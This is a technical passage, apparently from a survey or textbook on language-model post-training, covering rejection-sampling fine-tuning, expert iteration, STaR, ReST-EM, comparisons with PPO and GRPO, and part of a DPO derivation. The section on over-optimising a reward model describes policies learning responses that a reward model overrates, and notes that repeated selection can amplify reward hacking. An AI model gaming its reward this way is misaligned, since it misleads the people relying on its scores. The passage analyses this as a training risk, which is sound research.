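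The identity holds only while the samples come from the current policy. After one update, the samples come from a slightly older policy, and cloning has no equivalent of PPO's probability ratio to correct for the difference. If the trainer keeps training on the same samples, the model approaches the old policy restricted to its successes. That is a reasonable target, but the updates no longer follow the policy gradient.

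How the trainer selects responses also affects the gradient. If scores are continuous and the trainer keeps only the best response in each group, the weights no longer equal the rewards. If the trainer keeps the same number of successes for every prompt, the gradient becomes that of log p(x) instead of p(x), which multiplies each prompt's weight by 1/p(x). The weight of a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time then grows by a factor of nine relative to that of a prompt it solves 90% of the time.

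### Expert iteration

One round of selection can only pick from what the model already writes. Expert iteration repeats the process, so that each round selects from a better model's attempts. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method for the board game Hex, in which players compete to connect opposite sides of a grid. Each round has four steps:

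1. The current network, called the apprentice, plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. An expert, which is a slow search procedure, chooses a move in each position by looking ahead.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices.
4. The search uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to explore, which makes the expert stronger.

The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of games from a position and favours the moves that turn out well. An apprentice that cloned the plain search roughly matched it, winning 87 of 162 games. When the same apprentice guided the search, the guided search beat the plain search in 97% of games. Plain search with twice as many simulations beat the original in only 56%. After further rounds, the system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, with both running 10,000 search iterations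 per move. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, used the same method for Go.

Anthony and colleagues note that progress in a round is limited by how much better the search is than the apprentice and by how much of that advantage the apprentice learns. A version that pools the data from all rounds is close to DAgger, and becomes DAgger if the expert stops improving. They also found that a network trained to copy how often the search explored each move played better than one trained to copy only its final choice, although the two predicted the search's moves about equally well. Language-model versions usually copy only the winning responses, so they lose the information in the full distribution.

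For language models, the search is usually best-of-n. Suppose scores are continuous and cloning is perfect, and let F(y) be the chance that a response from the original model scores below y. After one round of best-of-4, the new model's chance of scoring below y is F(y)⁴, because all four original samples had to score below y. After a second round it is (F(y)⁴)⁴ = F(y)¹⁶, and after a third it is F(y)⁶⁴. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore produce the same policy as best-of-64 from the original model.

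| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent selection from the original model | Average percentile on the original model's scores | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One sample | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 80.0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 94.1 | 1.84 |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 98.5 | 3.17 |

The final model does with one response what the original needed 64 to do. This saving depends on perfect cloning, which in practice requires a great many selected responses per round. The table also shows that adding up the drift from each round underestimates the total. Each round moves the model 0.64 nats from its predecessor, which adds up to 1.9 over three rounds, but the final model is 3.17 nats from where it started.

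When responses are scored only as right or wrong, further rounds of expert iteration help because cloning is imperfect and because a better model solves some prompts for the first time, which provides new training data. If the model cloned the accepted responses perfectly, it would succeed every time after one round on any prompt the original model could ever solve, so a second round would add nothing.

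### STaR: adding reasoning that reaches a known answer

Many datasets contain questions and answers but no worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used expert iteration to fill the gap, starting from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a handful of worked examples. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats these steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each question.
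2. The trainer keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the trainer supplies the correct answer as a hint and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The trainer keeps this reasoning if it reaches the answer, and deletes the hint from the training example.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the *original* model on everything kept, and uses the result in the next round.

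The third step, rationalisation, lets the model learn from questions it fails. In the plain loop, a model that stops solving new questions gets no new training data and stops improving. With a hint, it can generate reasoning for questions beyond its current ability. On two-digit addition, one round with rationalisation raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. Without rationalisation, the model had to become good at short sums before it made progress on longer ones.

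On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning to give answers directly. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalisation and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rationalisation made little difference, with scores of 10.1% without it and 10.7% with it. The hints had produced usable solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems.

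Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR departs from the policy gradient by taking many gradient steps on one batch and by using the model's most likely response instead of a random sample. Rationalisation departs further from it, because the model writes the reasoning when given the answer and then learns to produce that reasoning without being given the answer.

### ReST and ReST-EM

ReST (reinforced self-training), which Gulcehre and colleagues tested on machine translation in 2023, uses graded scores. It draws a large batch of samples, fine-tunes on those above a threshold, then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the same batch. It draws new samples only after several such passes. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues simplified the procedure for right-or-wrong rewards and called the result ReST-EM. In each round, the model writes 32 solutions to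 each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 to each problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks. ReST-EM discards the wrong solutions and fine-tunes on the rest. Unlike ReST, it adds no human solutions and starts fine-tuning from the base model every round.

The "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here the goal is to raise the log-probability of success on each prompt. For any distribution q over responses, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on it:

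$$\log\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\log r(x,y)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,\pi\bigr)$$

The algorithm raises this bound in two alternating steps. The E-step holds the policy π fixed and finds the best q. The right-hand side has the same form as the KL-penalised objective, with log r as the reward, β equal to 1 and the current policy as the reference, so it has the same kind of solution:

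$$q^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'|x)\,r(x,y')}$$

With 0/1 rewards, q* is the current policy conditioned on success, so sampling from the policy and discarding the failures gives exact samples from q*. The M-step holds q fixed and minimises KL(q‖π) over π, which is behaviour cloning on the filtered samples.

Suppose a model gives four solutions probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two are correct. The E-step reweights these probabilities to 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. The correct solutions keep their four-to-one ratio, so the ideal step does not favour one correct method over another. A perfect M-step would then raise the success rate from 50% to 100%.

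Exact EM never lowers the success rate on the training prompts, but this guarantee doesn't cover new problems, and real training only approximates exact EM because samples are finite and optimisation is imperfect. ReST-EM's loss also omits the denominator of q*, so it weights each problem in proportion to how often the model solves it, whereas exact EM would weight every solvable problem equally.

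In the experiments, Google's PaLM 2 models gained about 6 percentage points on each benchmark and did better than when trained on human solutions. Part of this advantage came from quantity, since the model could write several solutions per problem. To control for this, Singh and colleagues used about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each, and the model-written solutions still worked better. They suggest that these solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to the model's own distribution.

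Repeating the loop helped somewhat. On MATH, the largest PaLM 2 scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. Restarting from the base model each round, rather than continuing from the latest model, gave similar scores on APPS but substantially higher scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data.

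### Human ratings as the filter

Human ratings can replace a verifier. OpenAI trained its FeedME models, including text-davinci-002, on human-written demonstrations and on model-written responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with human scorers. There is no reward model to exploit, but a person must rate every candidate, so sampling 64 responses to each of 10,000 prompts would require 640,000 ratings. A reward model trained on far fewer comparisons can rank all 640,000 responses.

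### What the method needs

These methods can learn from a problem only if at least one sampled solution is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 32 attempts will all fail in 72% of cases, and the problem will then contribute no training data. Zelikman and colleagues could not get GPT-2 to improve even on arithmetic, because it almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

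Easy prompts can also dominate the training set. With 32 samples each, a problem with a 90% success rate supplies about 29 accepted solutions and one with a 10% rate about 3. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most 10 per problem, which reduces the ratio in this example from about 10:1 to 3:1. Selecting the responses with the highest reward-model scores across the whole dataset creates a similar imbalance. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, taking the top response for each prompt covers all five prompts, but taking the top five responses overall selects two for one prompt and none for another. Scores are often higher on easy prompts, so selecting across the whole dataset tends to leave out the hard ones.

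The scorer must also be accurate, and a correct final answer can be weak evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 25% of five-way multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. Its guesses are right 20% of the time, so every 100 questions produce 25 sound answers and 15 lucky ones. More than a third of the accepted reasoning is therefore unsound. With only two options, the share rises to 60%. It is also higher on harder questions, where sound reasoning is rarer.

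### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Such errors were common in STaR's accepted reasoning on CommonsenseQA. Sometimes the model merely asserted that its chosen answer had the property the question asked for. Crowd workers still tended to rank STaR's reasoning above the untrained model's when both reached the right answer. The test had only 20 participants and measured how convincing the reasoning looked, not whether it was valid.

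Random sampling and rationalisation, the two main ways of getting more solutions to hard problems, can both produce more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the evidence conflicts on which to prefer. Zelikman and colleagues found that more random sampling produced more of these false positives, and that on arithmetic the model's working eventually became meaningless, so they preferred rationalisation. Singh and colleagues found that rationalisation substantially increased false positives, and preferred random sampling. The difference may come from the models, since a stronger model's random samples are more likely to contain sound solutions, or from the tasks, since a competition problem with a numerical answer is hard to get right by luck.

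A proof checker largely avoids the problem because it tests every step, so a verified proof cannot reach its conclusion by luck. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs written in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each line. The program also measures proof length exactly. In each round, the model proposed four shorter versions of each proof. The training procedure kept the shortest valid version if it cut the length by at least 20%, then fine-tuned the model on the proofs it had kept.

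### Gains that stop after a few rounds

Gu and colleagues measured how much the model shortened proofs, using either one attempt or the best of 32. MiniF2F consists mostly of competition problems, while PutnamBench takes its problems from a harder university contest and has much longer proofs.

| Stage | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
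|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Round 1 | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Round 2 | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Round 3 | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |

On miniF2F, the single-attempt gains shrank from 16 points to 12 and then 4. On PutnamBench, they stayed small but steady, so the method had not stopped working there after three rounds.

On other tasks, further rounds can make the model worse. ReST-EM's accuracy on the APPS training problems kept rising, but its test accuracy fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. Each round generates new solutions to the same problems, so the model eventually learns the answers to a fixed list. One safeguard is to test the model after each round on problems it has not trained on and stop when its score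 falls.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found a much sharper reversal with REINFORCE. A 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on programming tasks rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That run used one random seed, but shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes also rose and then collapsed. The result is relevant to expert iteration because plain REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step. However, expert iteration may not collapse in the same way, because STaR and ReST-EM return to the original model every round, so damage cannot accumulate in the weights.

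### Diversity and pass@k

A model can become more accurate while solving a narrower range of problems. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If c of n samples for a problem are correct, the standard estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a lower pass@1 than one that always solves half the problems and never solves the others (30% against 50%). With ten attempts per problem, however, the first model reaches 97% while the second stays at 50%. The first is also the better starting point for further expert iteration, because it produces correct solutions to learn from on every problem.

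Repeated selection can narrow a model in two ways. With continuous scores, the narrowing is intended. After three perfect rounds of best-of-4, the average response is in the top 2% of the original distribution. With right-or-wrong scores, the ideal E-step preserves the proportions among correct solutions, but a finite sample does not. If a method accounts for 2% of a model's correct solutions to a problem and the trainer keeps ten, there is an 82% chance that none of them uses it. A model that fits those data closely will use the method less, so it is even less likely to appear in the next round.

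Experimental results differ on how serious this is. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied repeated supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a combination of the two, and described a "self-improvement reversal", which Lin summarises as a rise in pass@1 alongside less varied outputs and worse results on unfamiliar problems. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k they tested, although the gain was usually largest at k = 1. Majority-vote accuracy on MATH, using 64 samples, also rose from 44.0% to 48.8%. In the proof-shortening experiment, best-of-32 results improved in all three rounds, whereas reinforcement learning after the second round greatly improved single attempts but did little for the best of 32.

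Loss of diversity is therefore a risk but not inevitable. ReST-EM used only a few rounds, capped the solutions per problem and restarted from the base model, all of which should limit the loss. Pass@k also measures only whether a model can reach a correct answer, so a model could keep the same pass@k while writing all its solutions the same way.

Training only on successes can also affect calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as prioritising accuracy and often making calibration much worse. This is plausible because the accepted data contain confident, correct solutions and no examples of the model recognising that it might be wrong.

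### Over-optimising a reward model

When the scorer is a reward model, stronger selection also finds more of its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for best-of-n and PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and observed the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

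$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the size of the reward model; this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models delayed the fall. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the same KL does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

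These results come from GPT-3-era models and an artificial judge, so the shapes of the curves are more useful today than the numbers. They also concern best-of-n without training, but the best-of-64 calculation shows how they apply to expert iteration. Three rounds of best-of-four against an unchanged reward model exert the same selection pressure as best-of-64. New human comparisons between rounds can correct the reward model on the kinds of response that the policy has started to produce. Without them, each round trains the policy to imitate responses that the reward model overrates, and repeated selection can amplify reward hacking.

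### Learning from the failures

Discarding failures is especially wasteful on long tasks, where an unsuccessful attempt may consist mostly of sensible steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) studied software agents, which read code, edit files and run tests over many steps. In the public dataset they used, 61% of the runs had failed. They gave 5,000 failed runs to Claude 4 Sonnet, which labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. During training, they left the harmful steps out of the loss but kept them in the context. This taught the model what to do after a mistake, which ordinary demonstrations seldom show, without teaching it to make the mistake.

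The team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved | Resolved in at least one of 7 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% | – |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2% | 45.8% |

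With masking, the failed runs helped slightly instead of hurting. The gain of 1.3 points over training on successful runs alone was statistically significant, but pass@7 did not change, so the model became more reliable without solving a wider range of issues. The critic was also weak, finding only 28% of the harmful steps in a set of 444 that humans had labelled. When the team also masked the steps that the critic marked as harmful in successful runs, the score fell to 29.4%. The benefit may therefore depend as much on which runs the trainer masks as on the critic's judgement of individual steps.

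The runs came from a stronger teacher, so the experiment tested filtered distillation rather than a model learning from its own attempts. This may explain why the filter mattered little. Training on 5,000 failed runs alone, with no masking, still raised the score from 7% to about 28%, because even a stronger model's failed runs contain useful examples of how to work through a codebase.

Another option is to train the model away from its incorrect responses. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions per problem and gave correct ones a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −0.2. Multiplying the log-probability by a negative reward does not work on a fixed dataset, because the loss keeps falling without limit as a bad response's probability approaches zero, and this eventually ruins the model. For incorrect responses, RIFT replaces log π with the probability π itself, which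 bounds their contribution to the loss.

After training on MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.0% across seven mathematics benchmarks with RIFT and 25.6% with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7% and 45.8%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training on failures, because Liu and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for rejection sampling. The replacement also means that the penalty would have almost no effect if the trainer applied it to long responses as a whole. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 200-token response has a probability below one in a billion, and the gradient of the penalty shrinks by the same factor. The penalty can therefore matter only if the trainer applies it to individual tokens.

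## Expert iteration compared with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

When a verifier supplies the reward, expert iteration and reinforcement learning can use the same prompts and checks, so researchers can compare them directly. The results conflict: on the same school mathematics benchmark, expert iteration scored higher than PPO in one comparison and 15 points lower in another. It scored within a point of GRPO on harder mathematics and 8 points below GRPO on a counting task.

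### Opposite results on school mathematics

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote 96 solutions to every training question, and the team fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the distinct correct ones. PPO updated the current model after every 1,024 responses. The team ran both methods on GSM8K with and without a first stage of supervised fine-tuning, and on SVAMP, another set of word problems, only without it.

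| Benchmark and start | Model | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, supervised start | 7B | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| GSM8K, supervised start | 13B | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, no supervised start | 7B | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| GSM8K, no supervised start | 13B | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, no supervised start | 7B | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| SVAMP, no supervised start | 13B | 5% | 69% | 51% |

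PPO's one-point lead on GSM8K is too small to mean much, and on SVAMP expert iteration did much better from the same kind of start. From the supervised start, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 responses, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both took about a day, because PPO's memory needs slowed it down. In the runs without a supervised start, with 4 samples per question instead of 96, expert iteration needed about as many samples as PPO on GSM8K and finished only a few points lower.

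Havrilla and colleagues think the methods perform similarly because neither explores much. Given 96 attempts, most models of the same size solved a similar share of the problems, whichever method was used to train them. Both methods mostly made the model more likely to write solutions it could already find.

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got the opposite result with small models they had pretrained themselves. One had 150 million parameters, and its pretraining data included eight passes over TinyGSM, a synthetic collection of school problems with solutions written as Python code. PPO brought this model to 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration left it below 45%. Expert iteration generated more responses than PPO. With roughly 7,500 training questions in GSM8K, three rounds at 64 responses per question produce about 1.4 million, while PPO's ten passes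 at 8 per question produce about 600,000.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that expert iteration changed the model more slowly because every round restarted from the base model. This can't be the whole explanation, since Havrilla's team also restarted every round and found it crucial for good results. Stopping after three rounds may also have mattered, because the Llama 2 models took four or five rounds to level off without a supervised start.

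### Filtered training with fresh samples

Expert iteration can also refresh its samples as often as reinforcement learning does. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested a version called RAFT. In each iteration, the current model writes four solutions to each of 1,024 problems and is then fine-tuned on the correct ones. The problems came from a pool of about 860,000, so few problems came up often. A variant, RAFT++, adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

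| Method | Trains on failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its responses became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Letting token probabilities rise further before clipping kept the Llama model's responses more varied and improved its later results.

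The table also shows that the comparison depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Plain RAFT matched PPO on the Qwen model, but both scored about four points below GRPO. Comparing expert iteration only with PPO may therefore make it look more competitive with reinforcement learning than it is.

### Is GRPO a kind of supervised learning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that results like these are unsurprising. Reinforcement learning was designed for problems where actions change an uncertain environment and the learner must work out which actions earned the reward. A language model writing a solution only appends tokens to a text. The verifier scores the finished text and GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so the whole response is in effect a single action with a single reward.

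From there the argument is algebra. Samineni and colleagues drop the KL penalty, assume that no probability ratio reaches the clipping limit, and divide each group of responses into correct and incorrect ones. Suppose a fraction p of the group is correct and rewards are 1 or 0. GRPO's definition then gives each correct response an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each incorrect one −√(p/(1−p)). If the samples are fresh and differences in length are ignored, the update for that prompt is

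$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\bigl(g_+ - g_-\bigr)$$

where g₊ is the average of ∇log π over the correct responses and g₋ is the same average over the incorrect ones. The first term is ordinary cloning of the successes, and the second is cloning in reverse. The weight in front is largest when half the responses are correct and vanishes when they all get the same reward.

The algebra is sound, but it does not make GRPO equivalent to the rejection-sampling fine-tuning of the previous section, which has no second term. In their experiments on GSM8K and the arithmetic game Countdown, the supervised method that performed comparably to GRPO trained on both correct and incorrect responses, all sampled from the current policy. The assumption about clipping also matters, since RAFT++ did worse than plain RAFT when Xiong's team kept the probability ratio but removed the clipping. Experiments are still needed to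 determine whether fresh samples and incorrect responses matter.

### What failures add

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested rewarding correct responses and penalising incorrect ones separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B each way on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight fresh responses per problem. Both methods improved accuracy on a single attempt, and the penalty-only model was comparable to models trained with PPO and GRPO even though it never trained on a correct solution. With more than 8 attempts per problem, the reward-only model did worse than the untrained model, while the penalty-only model matched or beat the untrained model even at 256 attempts.

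In theory, this difference should not exist. The probabilities of correct and incorrect responses add up to 1, so raising the total for correct responses is the same objective as lowering the total for incorrect ones, with the same exact gradient. To see where the difference comes from, suppose a model gives one-token answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A and B are both correct. The table shows how each update changes the logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

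| Update | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward one sample of A | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Reward one sample of B | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Penalise one sample of C | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.80 |
| Average effect of rewarding A and B | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| Average effect of penalising C | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

The average updates are identical, but the individual updates differ. Rewarding a sample of A lowers the probability of B, which is also correct, more than it lowers that of the wrong answer, C. Penalising C raises the probability of both correct answers. With only a few samples, a correct answer that happens to come up early gains probability at the expense of equally good alternatives, and the model then samples it more often. Rewards also keep shifting probability among correct answers on problems the model always solves, where there are no wrong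 answers to penalise. This is consistent with the measurements of Zhu and colleagues, who found that the variety of the model's outputs fell quickly with rewards alone and stayed close to its original level with penalties alone.

The contrast was even sharper with Qwen3-4B. This model can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, but the team trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to GRPO's 93.9% and the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode. Rewards alone did not improve its accuracy. This is probably largely because the model already had the ability and only needed to stop writing in a less effective style. A penalty moves probability to the model's other likely outputs, so it helps only if those are good.

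This may be why some failures do harm. In Xiong's experiments with the Llama model, REINFORCE improved most when the trainer dropped problems on which all four responses were wrong. Such problems would be common for a weak model. One that solved every problem 13% of the time would get all four wrong in 57% of groups. Most of its remaining probability would then go to other wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores these groups. But in one of their tests, subtracting each problem's mean reward did not raise the reward, even though it also gives every response in an all-wrong group a weight of zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model considerably more than random wrong answers.

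### A controlled comparison

The most recent and most closely controlled comparison is from October 2026. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same prompts, verifier and response limit for both. In each problem, the model had to filter and transform a range of integers in several steps and report a single number, such as a count or a median. Problems were classed as easy if the base model solved them in at least 6 of 8 attempts, and as hard if it solved them at most once.

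Chaudhry built three training sets: 100 easy problems; 100 mixed problems, split about equally between easy, medium and hard; and the 73 "curated" problems from the mixed set that the base model solved sometimes but not always. For rejection sampling, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses per problem from the base model, once, and trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO used 64 new responses at each of 300 steps, so on the easy and mixed sets each method had 19,200 responses. Each figure below is the average of three runs on 300 new problems. The base model solved 67.3% of these problems.

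| Training set | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead, because Chaudhry tried nine configurations of rejection sampling on each training set and only one GRPO recipe, borrowed from earlier work. Longer responses do not explain the lead either. GRPO's models wrote more and hit the length limit more often, and truncated responses counted as wrong. GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points if every truncated rejection-sampling response had been right and every truncated GRPO response wrong. On a separate set of harder problems, GRPO's models hit the limit on 20% to 55% of responses, too many for a reliable comparison.

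Chaudhry used the curated set to test a popular explanation, that GRPO outperforms rejection sampling because it does not learn from problems whose responses are all right or all wrong. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that removing those problems in advance would let rejection sampling recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, training on the curated set gave accuracy 2.7 points lower than training on the full mixed set, a difference small enough to be noise.

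Sampling again from the improving model helped a little. Three rounds of expert iteration on the curated problems reached 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The first round reused the base model's responses, so only the other two used new samples. The 3.2 points are a rough estimate of the benefit of resampling, because this version also trained on more solutions, and re-running the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

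GRPO did not increase the number of problems that the model could solve in 64 attempts. On the first 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models between 95.7% and 96.7%. Because the base model missed only two problems, this test could hardly have detected new abilities. It does show that nearly all of GRPO's improvement came from more reliably solving problems that the base model solved occasionally. On hard test problems, GRPO training on the mixed set raised accuracy on one attempt from 29% to 58%, while rejection sampling left it at 30% or lower.

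These results come from one author, one model and one synthetic task, with at most 100 training problems. The comparison on the curated set was planned in advance, but GRPO drew more responses in it (19,200 against 14,016). Chaudhry added the two comparisons with equal numbers of responses, and the expert-iteration runs, after seeing the test results. GRPO led by similar margins on all three sets, so the extra responses were probably not decisive. A more serious limit is that single-round rejection sampling barely improved on the base model with so few problems, so GRPO's lead over it is nearly the same as GRPO's total gain over the base model. The experiment does not show that GRPO would beat a version of rejection sampling that drew new responses at every step.

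### Explaining the conflict

| Study | Starting model | Training problems | New samples for the filtered method | Result on single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | GSM8K, SVAMP | Every round, 2 to 5 rounds | From 1 point behind PPO to 18 ahead |
| Zhao and colleagues | Own model, 150M | GSM8K | Every round, 3 rounds | More than 15 points behind PPO |
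| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.2 3B | About 860,000 | Every iteration | RAFT++ 0.2 to 0.8 points behind GRPO |
| Chaudhry | Qwen3-4B-Base | 73 to 100 | Once, or 3 rounds | 8 to 11 points behind GRPO, or 8 with 3 rounds |

Most of these results fit the idea that filtered training works better when the model generates new samples more often. It nearly matched GRPO when it sampled in every iteration and fell well behind in both studies that stopped after one to three rounds. The exception is Havrilla's study, where a few rounds were enough to keep up with PPO. Each of those rounds sampled 96 responses to each of thousands of questions, and the study's PPO may have been a weaker baseline than GRPO.

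How much failures help probably depends on this refresh rate. Rewards and penalties have the same average effect only when the samples come from the current policy. With fresh samples and a huge supply of problems, leaving out failures lowered RAFT++'s score by less than a point. When a model trains for several passes on old successes from 100 problems, nothing in the data counteracts the errors it still makes. No experiment here measured how much failures would help in that setting.

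The starting model limits how much any of these methods can achieve. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as redistributing probability within what the model learned in pretraining. The Qwen3-4B result shows that the choice of method can still matter greatly when the best solutions are in a style the model seldom uses. The studies used models of very different sizes and training histories, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the starting model's effect.

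The balance of easy and hard problems may add to the gap, but it looks like a less important cause, because GRPO also led by 8.4 points on Chaudhry's easy set, which contained no hard problems. In the mixed set, hard problems made up a third of the total but supplied only 7% of the accepted solutions. GRPO corrected this imbalance during training. The share of groups that contributed nothing to its updates rose from under 30% to over 60%, so the problems it could not yet solve reliably made up more of each update.

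One more run would do much to separate the effect of sampling more often from the effect of training on failures. It would repeat GRPO on Chaudhry's curated problems with every negative advantage set to zero, keeping the learning rate, the number of steps and the fresh samples unchanged. Accuracy near 78% would mean that fresh samples account for most of the lead, while accuracy near 70% would point to the failures. A fuller experiment would cross three choices: sampling once or at every step, using or discarding failures, and leaving the problems as they are or weighting them equally. Running each combination three times on each of two starting models would take 48 runs. Chaudhry's longest GRPO runs took about nine hours each on one GPU, so the training would need roughly 430 GPU-hours, less than twice what the original study used.

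## Direct preference optimisation: derivation and assumptions

Only some language model tasks can be checked with answer keys or test suites. For others, such as summarising or giving advice, developers usually have human comparisons instead. The standard pipeline fits a reward model to these comparisons, then uses it to train the policy. DPO merges the two stages by using the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective to write the reward in terms of the policy, so fitting the comparisons trains the policy directly.

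### From the optimal policy to a loss

Taking logarithms of the closed-form optimum, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. The same β log Z(x) therefore appears in both rewards and cancels:

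$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

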